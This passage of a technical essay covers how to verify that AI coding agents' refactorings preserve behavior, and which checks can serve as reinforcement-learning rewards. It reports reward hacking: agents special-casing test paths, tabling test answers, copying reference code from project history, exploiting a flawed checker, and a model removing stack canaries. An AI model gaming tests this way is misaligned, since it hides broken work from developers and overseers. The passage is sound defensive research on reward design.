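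eaftan, in *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, describes the same problem from a Java upgrade at a large company. Java's documentation warns that its `HashMap` guarantees no particular order. In practice the order stayed the same for years at a time, so a new Java version that changed it could break code in thousands of places. Most of these dependencies were accidental.

The strict view is also easy to automate, because a script can compare two results without information about who uses them. But taken literally, it rules out almost any edit. XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* lists the "ridiculous limitations" it would impose: a programmer couldn't rename a method, touch anything that might affect performance or concurrency, or even change the program's text, since a security system might check the text against a checksum. Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, adds that users can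 force a project to stay compatible in ways its developers never wanted.

If every detail counted as behavior, accidental details of the first version would become permanent. The contract view avoids this. Developers leave details out of the documentation partly so that they can improve them later. The Google engineers agree that clear promises about an interface give its owner some freedom to change the rest.

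The contract view is hard to apply because many functions have no written contract. If nobody wrote down whether a discount of zero is valid, a reviewer has to guess, and a wrong guess lets the faulty version of `discount` through. The strict view is therefore the better default when the task is only to refactor, since the agent then has no reason to change any result. The contract view is more useful for deciding which exceptions to allow.

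### A refactoring that changed a missing value

Rachatasumrit and Kim's study of refactoring and tests includes an edit on which the two views could disagree. It comes from JMeter, a tool for testing how software performs under load. The method `JMeterVariables.get` looks up a variable by name:

```java
// Before
return (String) variables.get(key);

// After
String val = (String) variables.get(key);
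if (val == null) {
    return "";
}
return val;
```

When the variable was missing, the old version returned `null`, Java's equivalent of Python's `None`, while the new one returned an empty string. The researchers' detection tool detected a new local variable in a similar method body and labeled the edit "introduce explaining variable", a standard refactoring that names part of a calculation. Rachatasumrit and Kim checked the label by hand and marked it correct.

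They did this on purpose, because developers rarely refactor without changing anything else. They acknowledge that some readers may disagree with such a broad definition of refactoring. The definition makes sense for studying what developers do, but not for deciding whether an agent preserved behavior.

On the strict view, the edit changed behavior, because a caller that checks for `null` to find out whether a variable exists will now treat every variable as existing. On the contract view, it depends on what the developers promised. If they documented that a missing variable gives `null`, the edit broke the contract. If they didn't document this case, someone could defend the empty string as a safer result. But the added `if` only serves to change the result, so it goes beyond a request to refactor, even if it is an improvement.

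### Errors, logs, order and rounding

Suppose a function raises a `KeyError` for an unknown customer, and the agent's version raises a `ValueError`. A caller that catches only `KeyError` will crash, so most engineers would reject the change. They are more likely to disagree if only the message changes, from "unknown customer" to "no such customer". Few callers use the message, but some scripts search for its exact words.

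A check can usually ignore differences in logs, but not in an audit log that a company keeps as a record of payments. In another JMeter edit that Rachatasumrit and Kim counted as a refactoring, the developer gave the error message its own variable. If the message was missing, the new code also showed the user a standard one and logged a warning. Users can see the standard message, but the extra log line matters only if a person or another program reads the log.

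Changing the order of results changes behavior when the caller expects a particular order. If a function returns the set of customers who used a code, any order is correct, but if it returns them ranked by spending, a new order is a fault. Tests can also be too strict about order, as in eaftan's example of a test that requires three items from a `HashMap` in a fixed order.

An agent that rearranges arithmetic can change how the result is rounded. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. The difference is too small to matter on a receipt, but if the next line gives free delivery on totals above 0.6, only the first version gives it. A check that compares both the total and the delivery charge can tolerate the tiny difference in the total and still catch the different charge.

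### Private functions and public names

An agent might move the body of a private helper function into its only caller and delete the helper. Under the contract view, this is acceptable because outside code was not supposed to call the helper. A strict check that compares every function would reject the refactoring.

However, outside code can run private code without naming it. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (2020) describes yasson, a Java framework that uses a separate library to handle JSON. When the researchers ran yasson, it called 87 of the library's methods, only two of which belonged to classes in the library's exported interface. A library can return an object whose class is private, and its users can then call that object's methods. An agent may be free to rename or reorganize such a class, but it has to preserve what users get when they call those methods. Testing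 through public functions checks this without tying the tests to the private structure.

Changing a public function's interface counts as a change in behavior if the agent can't update every caller. Fowler (2007), in *Is Changing Interfaces Refactoring*, counts a rename as a refactoring if the programmer changes all the callers too. Fowler (2003), in *Published Interface*, calls an interface "published" if code outside the project uses it. Renaming `discount` to `apply_discount` is harmless inside a shop's own program once every call uses the new name, but in a published library it breaks programs that the agent can't see.

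Models often change public interfaces even when told not to. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, had five models refactor 150 files from 15 open-source Java projects. The researchers supplied information about the code that used each file and asked the models to preserve its public methods. This produced 1,455 complete refactorings, 864 of which had detailed records of the changes:

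| Change detected | Share of the 864 |
|---|---|
| Changed the file's dependencies, such as its imports | 82.9% |
| Changed the signature of a public or protected method | 26.7% |
| Removed part of the public interface | 9.5% |

A method's signature is its name and parameters, and a protected method is one that subclasses can use. Direct signs of damage were less common. In 7.3 percent of all 1,455 refactorings, the researchers detected at least one caller that still used something the refactoring had removed.

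Their screening rules labeled 93.8 percent of the refactorings high-risk. Five changes to a file's dependencies were enough for the label, and a rule this strict about structure can easily reject harmless work. For example, replacing the single line `import java.util.*` with four specific imports would count as five changes, even though the program could behave exactly as before. Only 65 refactorings had conclusive test results. Sixty of these passed, including 50 labeled high-risk.

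Waseem and colleagues don't treat the label as proof of a fault. They searched the code for text patterns and did not compile the refactorings, so even the signature figures may include mistakes. They also chose files with visible connections to other code. *REFINE* (2026) found fewer changes of this kind. Each of three models preserved public method signatures in 86 to 94 percent of its 450 refactorings.

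### Concurrency, speed and memory

Suppose a shop's program locks the stock count while it checks and updates it, so that two customers can't both buy the last item. An agent shortens the locked part by moving the check outside it. Tests that make one purchase at a time give the same results, but two simultaneous purchases of the last item can now both succeed. Most engineers would call this a fault on either view, but it is hard to detect because it appears only with certain timing. They are more likely to disagree about whether two background tasks must finish in the same order as before. Oliveira and colleagues include timing and synchronization in their definition of observable behavior, while Gheyi and colleagues' definition leaves out running time.

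An agent can also change how much memory a program needs. If it replaces code that reads a file line by line with code that loads the whole file, the output is the same on a small file, but the program may crash on a very large one.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *FRONTIERREFACTOR*, measured what happens to speed. Six agents attempted 60 tasks three times each, with instructions to make working code faster without changing what callers could observe. Half of the tasks also required a new programming language. Of the 1,080 submissions, 774 passed every behavior check:

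| Speed of the 774 that passed | Submissions | Share of all 1,080 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurably faster | 329 | 30.5% |
| No clear improvement | 237 | 21.9% |
| Slower | 208 | 19.3% |

Code that passed the behavior checks was not necessarily faster. Across the 60 tasks, how often agents passed these checks had almost no correlation (0.042) with how often they achieved a speedup. One agent rewrote a dictionary lookup in TypeScript and cut its speed by more than half. Another made an image parser about thirty times slower.

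Some of the 208 slowdowns may be measurement noise. Wang and colleagues counted a submission as faster only if it beat the original by a clear margin, but counted it as slower if it was behind by any amount. When they timed the original code against itself, an apparent gain of up to about 7 percent could occur by chance on a typical task, so a loss of a few percent is weak evidence of a real slowdown. The agents were also trying to improve speed, so 19.3 percent is not an estimate for ordinary refactoring, where the code may change less but nobody is paying attention to speed.

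Clearer code often justifies a small slowdown, but not a thirtyfold one, which users will notice and which may cause other programs to time out. A limit on running time can distinguish the two if it is set well beyond the normal variation between runs.

### Reducing false rejections

The most useful remedy is to write down what has to stay the same before the agent starts. Wang and colleagues call this the observable contract. It fixes what callers can see, such as function signatures, return types and command-line options, and leaves the internal design free. For `discount`, such a declaration might read:

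| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Allowed stored values | Any number from 0 up |
| Name | `apply_discount` may replace `discount` |
| Return value | Must be equal |
| Errors | Same type, but the message may differ |
| Log lines | Ignored |
| Running time | No more than twice the original's |

This declaration settles the question about zero and makes the faulty version wrong. The agent should see the declaration too, since it can't respect a limit it hasn't been shown. Writing the rules in advance also prevents a reviewer from excusing a fault after seeing the patch.

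The next step is to normalize the outputs by removing permitted differences, as DiffTestGen does with timestamps. A script can also sort lists whose order doesn't matter. For decimal numbers, Wang and colleagues accept a new result y in place of the original x if:

|y − x| ≤ 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁹ × |x|

For a result of 100, this tolerance allows a difference of about one ten-millionth. Integers must match exactly. Normalization should apply only to fields that need it, because sorting every list would also hide ranking mistakes.

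If the task permits a rename, the comparison needs an adapter so that the same tests can call both versions, as in SemaDiff:

```python
def discount(code, table, default):
    return apply_discount(code, table, default)
```

The adapter should only pass on the arguments and return the result. If it could do more, the agent could use it to compensate for a fault in the refactored function, and the comparison would pass even though the function was still broken. For a published library, the agent can leave such an adapter in the finished code so that existing programs keep working.

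Finally, the builder can calibrate the check on code that should pass, most simply by comparing the original with itself. Wang and colleagues ran their candidate tests five times and dropped 31 tasks whose outputs varied. Dropping such tasks prevents false rejections but can also remove programs that depend on timing or concurrency.

A more demanding trial is to run the check on refactorings known to be correct. In the same benchmark, solutions by human experts passed every check on all 60 tasks. A check that accepts 60 out of 60 correct refactorings has, with 95 percent confidence, a false-rejection rate below about 5 percent on similar refactorings. The builder also needs some faulty refactorings, because a check that accepts everything would pass this trial.

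Choosing correct examples takes care, because a commit that developers or researchers call a refactoring may still change behavior, as about half of the commits in the SemaDiff study did. If the check's builder used the `JMeterVariables.get` edit as a correct example, a good check would reject it, and the builder might then loosen the check to treat `null` and an empty string as equal. The builder should therefore examine each rejected example before loosening the check.

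## Which checks can serve as a training reward

A check that misses a fault in finished code lets one bad patch through. If the check supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the miss also makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake, because training reinforces whatever passes the check.

### What training does to undetected faults

The counts from Dristi and Dwyer's study of small Python programs can illustrate the effect. Suppose, as before, that every equivalent refactoring passes the existing tests. At first, 79.3 percent of the refactorings pass, and 5.7 percent are broken but undetected. Now suppose that training removes only the failures the tests detect, and spreads their share evenly over everything that passes:

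| Share of all refactorings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 73.6% | 92.8% |
| Broken, but passes the tests | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Broken, and fails a test | 20.7% | 0% |
| Pass rate | 79.3% | 100% |

The model improves overall, but hidden breakage rises from 5.7 to 7.2 percent, which a perfect pass rate does not reveal. This rise is calculated, not measured in training, and real training could turn out better or worse. If correct refactorings replaced all the removed failures, hidden breakage would stay at 5.7 percent. If faults that the tests miss replaced a quarter of them, it would reach about 11 percent.

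Faulty patches do end up in training data. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined bug fixes that other researchers had kept because they passed the task's tests, then used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan ran 873 of these fixes alongside the reference solutions, and 19.4 percent gave a different result on a case that the bug report described. A language model judged most of these differences harmless, but it judged 6.9 percent of the 873 fixes wrong. No person checked these judgments, and the sample left out fixes identical to the reference, so the true rate could differ somewhat.

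Whether training makes such faults more common seems to depend on the kind of fault. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of these studies, researchers trained a model on MBPP problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. The loose tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow over 800 training steps.

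In another study in the survey, researchers deliberately built a flaw into a checker for arithmetic problems, so that the word "python" triggered a reward for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a sound checker. When a flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

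### Random errors and permanent blind spots

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a simple rule for when a model can learn from an unreliable check:

J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

The paper's mathematical model predicts that correct answers eventually dominate if J is above zero, with errors in the check only slowing this down, and that wrong answers dominate if J is below zero. In experiments on Python problems with artificial errors, learning changed direction near J = 0, as predicted.

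The existing tests in Dristi and Dwyer's study missed 21.65 percent of broken refactorings, so J would be about 0.78. By this rule, training would eventually remove the breakage these tests miss as well, provided that errors are random, meaning that a check sometimes accepts a given faulty patch and sometimes rejects it. But a fixed test suite accepts the `or` version of `discount` every time. For that fault, the false-acceptance rate is 100 percent and J is 0, so the reward does not favor the correct version.

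Testing each attempt on new inputs can prevent a check from missing the same fault throughout training. Suppose each input has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the fault, and the check draws 20 new inputs each time. It catches the fault in only about 10 percent of attempts, but that is enough for the faulty version to receive less reward on average than the correct one. If the check instead records 20 inputs once and reuses them throughout training, it has about a 90 percent chance of never catching the fault.

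Training can tolerate a fair amount of random error in the reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.892 when the reward was wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction and 0.869 when it was wrong 30 percent of the time, though most of its results come from one run per setting. False acceptances may do somewhat more harm than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that when Rad and colleagues held J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 with mostly false acceptances and 16.0 with mostly false rejections, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

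### The checks compared

| Check | False acceptance | False rejection | Cost per attempt | Repeatability | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | High where tests are thin | Low, unless tests depend on internal details | One test run | High | Easy if the agent can change the tests |
| Recorded tests | Moderate: misses faults outside the recorded inputs | Low if outputs are stable and interfaces stay the same | One replay | High | Hard if the inputs are hidden |
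| Differential testing | Lower, but depends on the search | Moderate: inputs may not be allowed | Minutes, plus model fees | Lower | Hard, because the inputs are new |
| Mutation analysis | Does not judge the patch | Does not judge the patch | None, if done before training | High | Hard, because the agent plays no part in it |
| Equivalence checking | Very low within the tool's limits | High if "unknown" counts as failure | Seconds to hours | High, apart from timeouts | Hard, except where the tool's model is wrong |

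No single check is good enough to serve as a training reward on its own. Differential testing catches more faults than a fixed suite, but it can give the same patch a different score on a second run. A scoring program can make each rejection repeatable by saving the counterexample and rerunning it. A pass is harder to repeat, because another search might find a counterexample.

### Why false rejections make an agent timid

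Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a large refactoring, and all of them preserve behavior. Two reorganize the code thoroughly, and two make the smallest edit that satisfies the structure check. An overly strict test rejects one of the thorough attempts, so it gets a reward of 0 and the other three get 1. If each attempt's credit is its reward minus the average of 0.75, the thorough attempts get an average credit of −0.25 and the small ones get +0.25. Training then moves the agent toward small edits.

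This happens because a larger edit has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each edited function carries a 2 percent risk of a false rejection, a correct edit passes 96 percent of the time when it changes two functions, but 67 percent when it changes twenty.

Rewarding thoroughness helps only up to a point. CodeTaste gives an attempt that passes the tests a score equal to the share of structural rules it satisfies. A thorough refactoring that satisfies every rule but passes half the time therefore averages 0.5, less than the 0.6 earned by a small edit that satisfies 60 percent of the rules and always passes. The builder still has to fix the tests that reject correct work.

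Nobody has measured this effect in refactoring, but models do learn to avoid false rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe one that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. Thillen and colleagues found that agents often make minimal, insufficient changes unless told to plan a refactoring first. The researchers did not trace this to training rewards, and it could have other causes.

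### Keeping the checks out of reach

An agent that can see a check's inputs can write code that works only for those inputs. Rajan found examples in the training data. One fix contained a special case for the exact path the test examined. Another checked for the random numbers the test generated and returned answers from a table.

Agents also look for finished solutions. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that models copied reference code during training, either from the project's version history or from an old build left in the environment. It removed these copies, isolated the protected test files and restored them before scoring. A refactoring task needs the same precautions, since the developers' own refactoring may be in the project's history. The original program used for comparison should also run in a separate container, where the new code cannot call it.

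Hiding the test inputs is not always enough, because the model can learn something about them from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs in which the model went through the training problems about 30 times and made 16 attempts each time, for a total of about 480 scored attempts per problem. Over that many attempts, a model can learn which shortcuts pass a fixed test suite, even if it never sees the tests. Inputs generated after submission are harder to learn because they differ from one attempt to the next.

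The agent should still be able to run the existing tests, as a developer would. Only the recorded inputs and the later search need to stay hidden from it.

### A layered reward

The checks can run in sequence, starting with those that need the least compute. Mutation analysis comes before training, so that the builder can reject or repair tasks with weak tests. In the MBPP study, fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong programs that earned a reward. Each new test first has to pass on the reference solution, because 61.9 percent of the repair tests that a model wrote for Rajan failed on it.

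During training, each attempt then goes through six stages:

1. **Build.** The scoring program applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository, restores the protected tests and compiles or loads the code.
2. **Structure check.** It confirms that the requested refactoring took place.
3. **Existing tests.** It runs the repository's own suite.
4. **Recorded tests.** It replays hidden inputs and compares the results with those of the original.
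5. **Differential search.** It generates new inputs aimed at the changed lines and runs both versions on them. A difference counts only if it happens again on a second run, the input is allowed and the task's rules don't permit the difference.
6. **Proof where feasible.** For small functions without outside effects, a solver looks for a proof or a counterexample. If it reaches no conclusion, the result of the earlier stages stands.

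An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes every stage. If it fails one, it gets 0 and skips the rest. Adding up points for each stage would be worse, because an agent could fail the behavior checks and still earn most of the reward. Chambon and colleagues likewise recommend rewarding speed only when the code is correct.

A graded score for behavior has a similar problem. Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing tool reports the share of inputs on which two versions agree. In the earlier example with stored values from 0 to 99, the faulty `discount` would score about 0.99, so a broken refactoring would earn almost the full reward. The tool can also give a yes-or-no answer, which works better as a training reward.

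Strict stages make success rarer. If every attempt at a task earns 0, each one gets a credit of 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded only programs that were both correct and fast, they found that 40 to 50 percent of groups of attempts at the same problem could have identical rewards at the start of training. They made more attempts at each problem to reduce that share.

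### What the differential stage costs

At the rates Hu and colleagues measured for DiffTestGen, checking 10,000 attempts would cost about $410 in model fees and take about 2,640 machine-hours, or a little over a day on 100 machines.

Running the search only on attempts that pass the earlier checks saves money, but the savings shrink as training raises the pass rate. In SWE Refactor Bench, 88 of 520 attempts reached the final search. At that rate, 1,692 of 10,000 attempts would need the search, which would cost about $70 and take about 450 machine-hours. At the 79.3 percent pass rate from the Python study, it would cost about $325 and take about 2,100 machine-hours.

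A full training run can involve far more than 10,000 attempts. Chambon and colleagues used about 480,000, at roughly 48 per step for 10,000 steps. At DiffTestGen's rates, checking all of them would cost nearly $20,000 and take about 127,000 machine-hours, while training their smallest model took about 1,500 GPU-hours. Their attempts were short competition programs, which need a much simpler check than a change to a large library, but running time would be the main obstacle in repository refactoring.

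For self-contained functions, Dristi and Dwyer's tool takes less computing time. It creates one input generator for each original program, reuses it for every candidate, and can stop at the first difference. With its default limit of 60 seconds per comparison, 10,000 attempts would need at most about 167 hours of fuzzing. But it compares only return values and printed output, so it would miss a refactoring that writes the wrong file.

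The builder could also search only a random sample of the survivors. The model would then lose the reward for only some of its faults, which may be enough to discourage them. Occasional checks seem to work less well when a flaw is easy to exploit. In the study with the deliberately flawed checker, using a reliable checker at every tenth step let a stalled model recover slowly. Preventing a complete collapse took a reliable check at every second step, and even then the model kept exploiting the flaw.

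### What researchers have tried

In an early experiment, *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning* (Palit and Sharma, 2024) trained small models to move part of a Java method into a new one. The reward was the sum of three scores: 1 or −1 for whether the syntax was valid, 1 or 0 for whether the code compiled, and 1 or −1 for whether RefactoringMiner detected the requested refactoring. It included no test of behavior, so a refactoring that gave wrong results could earn the maximum of 3.

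The researchers then tested refactorings of 122 methods, using unit tests that GPT-4o had written and they had checked by hand. After their best model learned to imitate developers' refactorings, 41 of its refactorings passed. Adding reinforcement learning raised that to 66, while reinforcement learning without the imitation stage reached only 21. Rewarding structure and compilation therefore raised the test pass rate too, probably because more of the code compiled. But 79.8 percent of the final model's refactorings compiled and only 54 percent passed, so about a quarter compiled and still failed.

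Little work on refactoring has followed. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a broad survey, describes only this approach in its discussion of reinforcement learning for refactoring. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes rewarding each step of an agent's work, partly to make refactoring safer. The reward is based in part on compiler diagnostics and on whether an edit can be applied safely. Diagnostics can catch a missing name or a wrong type early, but they would be the same for both versions of `discount`.

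Code optimization provides more relevant evidence because optimized programs, like refactored ones, must preserve the original's behavior. The reward in *SuperCoder* is in effect a set of characterization tests. For each test input, the researchers replaced the supplied answer with the original program's output, and they hid the tests from the model. Training raised the share of programs that passed every test from 61.4 to 95.0 percent. When the researchers gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, the average speedup fell from 1.46 to 1.38 times.

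The 95 percent figure comes from the same kind of test as the reward, so it doesn't measure how much hidden breakage remained. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4 removed stack canaries, which stop a program when an overflow has corrupted part of its memory. Such tests may miss this change because the output stays the same on ordinary inputs. The program may also run faster without the canaries, so this reward would favor removing them.

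Chambon and colleagues tested whether using stronger tests in the reward produces a better model. They generated hundreds of thousands of extra tests for competition problems, keeping a test only if human solutions agreed on the answer. A model trained with the original tests solved 43.5 percent of new problems, and one trained with the extra tests solved 46.9 percent. Rewarding speed on the larger tests without further precautions lowered the figure to about 43 percent. The 3.4-point gain from the extra tests is more encouraging than the MBPP result, but the models wrote new programs rather than refactoring existing ones.

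*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) comes closest to a search after submission. When several attempts pass the tests, a grading agent inspects them, runs targeted checks and ranks them. Training then shifts credit from the worse attempts to the better ones. This can discourage patches that, for example, weaken validation, and it doesn't require new tests for every task. But for a refactoring, a confirmed counterexample should remove the reward rather than just lower the patch's rank.

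Fang and colleagues went further and trained on proofs of equivalence, but only for single functions in a compiler's language. No one has published an experiment that trained a coding agent to refactor whole repositories with a reward based on differential testing. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies that used agents to check long coding tasks. Companies may have unpublished evidence. Thillen and colleagues note that OpenAI reports training its models on large refactorings but hasn't disclosed how it evaluates them.

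### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same refactoring tasks with three different rewards. The first reward would use the build, structure check and existing tests. The second would add recorded tests, and the third would also add a differential search. Each reward would need several training runs, because two runs with the same reward can produce different results.

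The researchers would then give every trained model new tasks and examine the refactorings that pass the existing tests. They should check these refactorings with verifiers and inputs not used in training, and people should confirm the counterexamples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in hidden breakage from 7.2 to 3.6 percent, they would need about 620 passing refactorings per group, and more if results vary much between runs.

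The researchers should run the same audit before training and at several points during it. If hidden breakage in the first group rose well above the level predicted from its starting point, the agent would probably be learning to exploit gaps in the tests. If it stayed level or fell, as the MBPP result suggests it might, the extra stages would be harder to justify. The researchers should also measure how much of each requested refactoring the agents completed, since a stricter reward could reduce breakage by making them attempt less.
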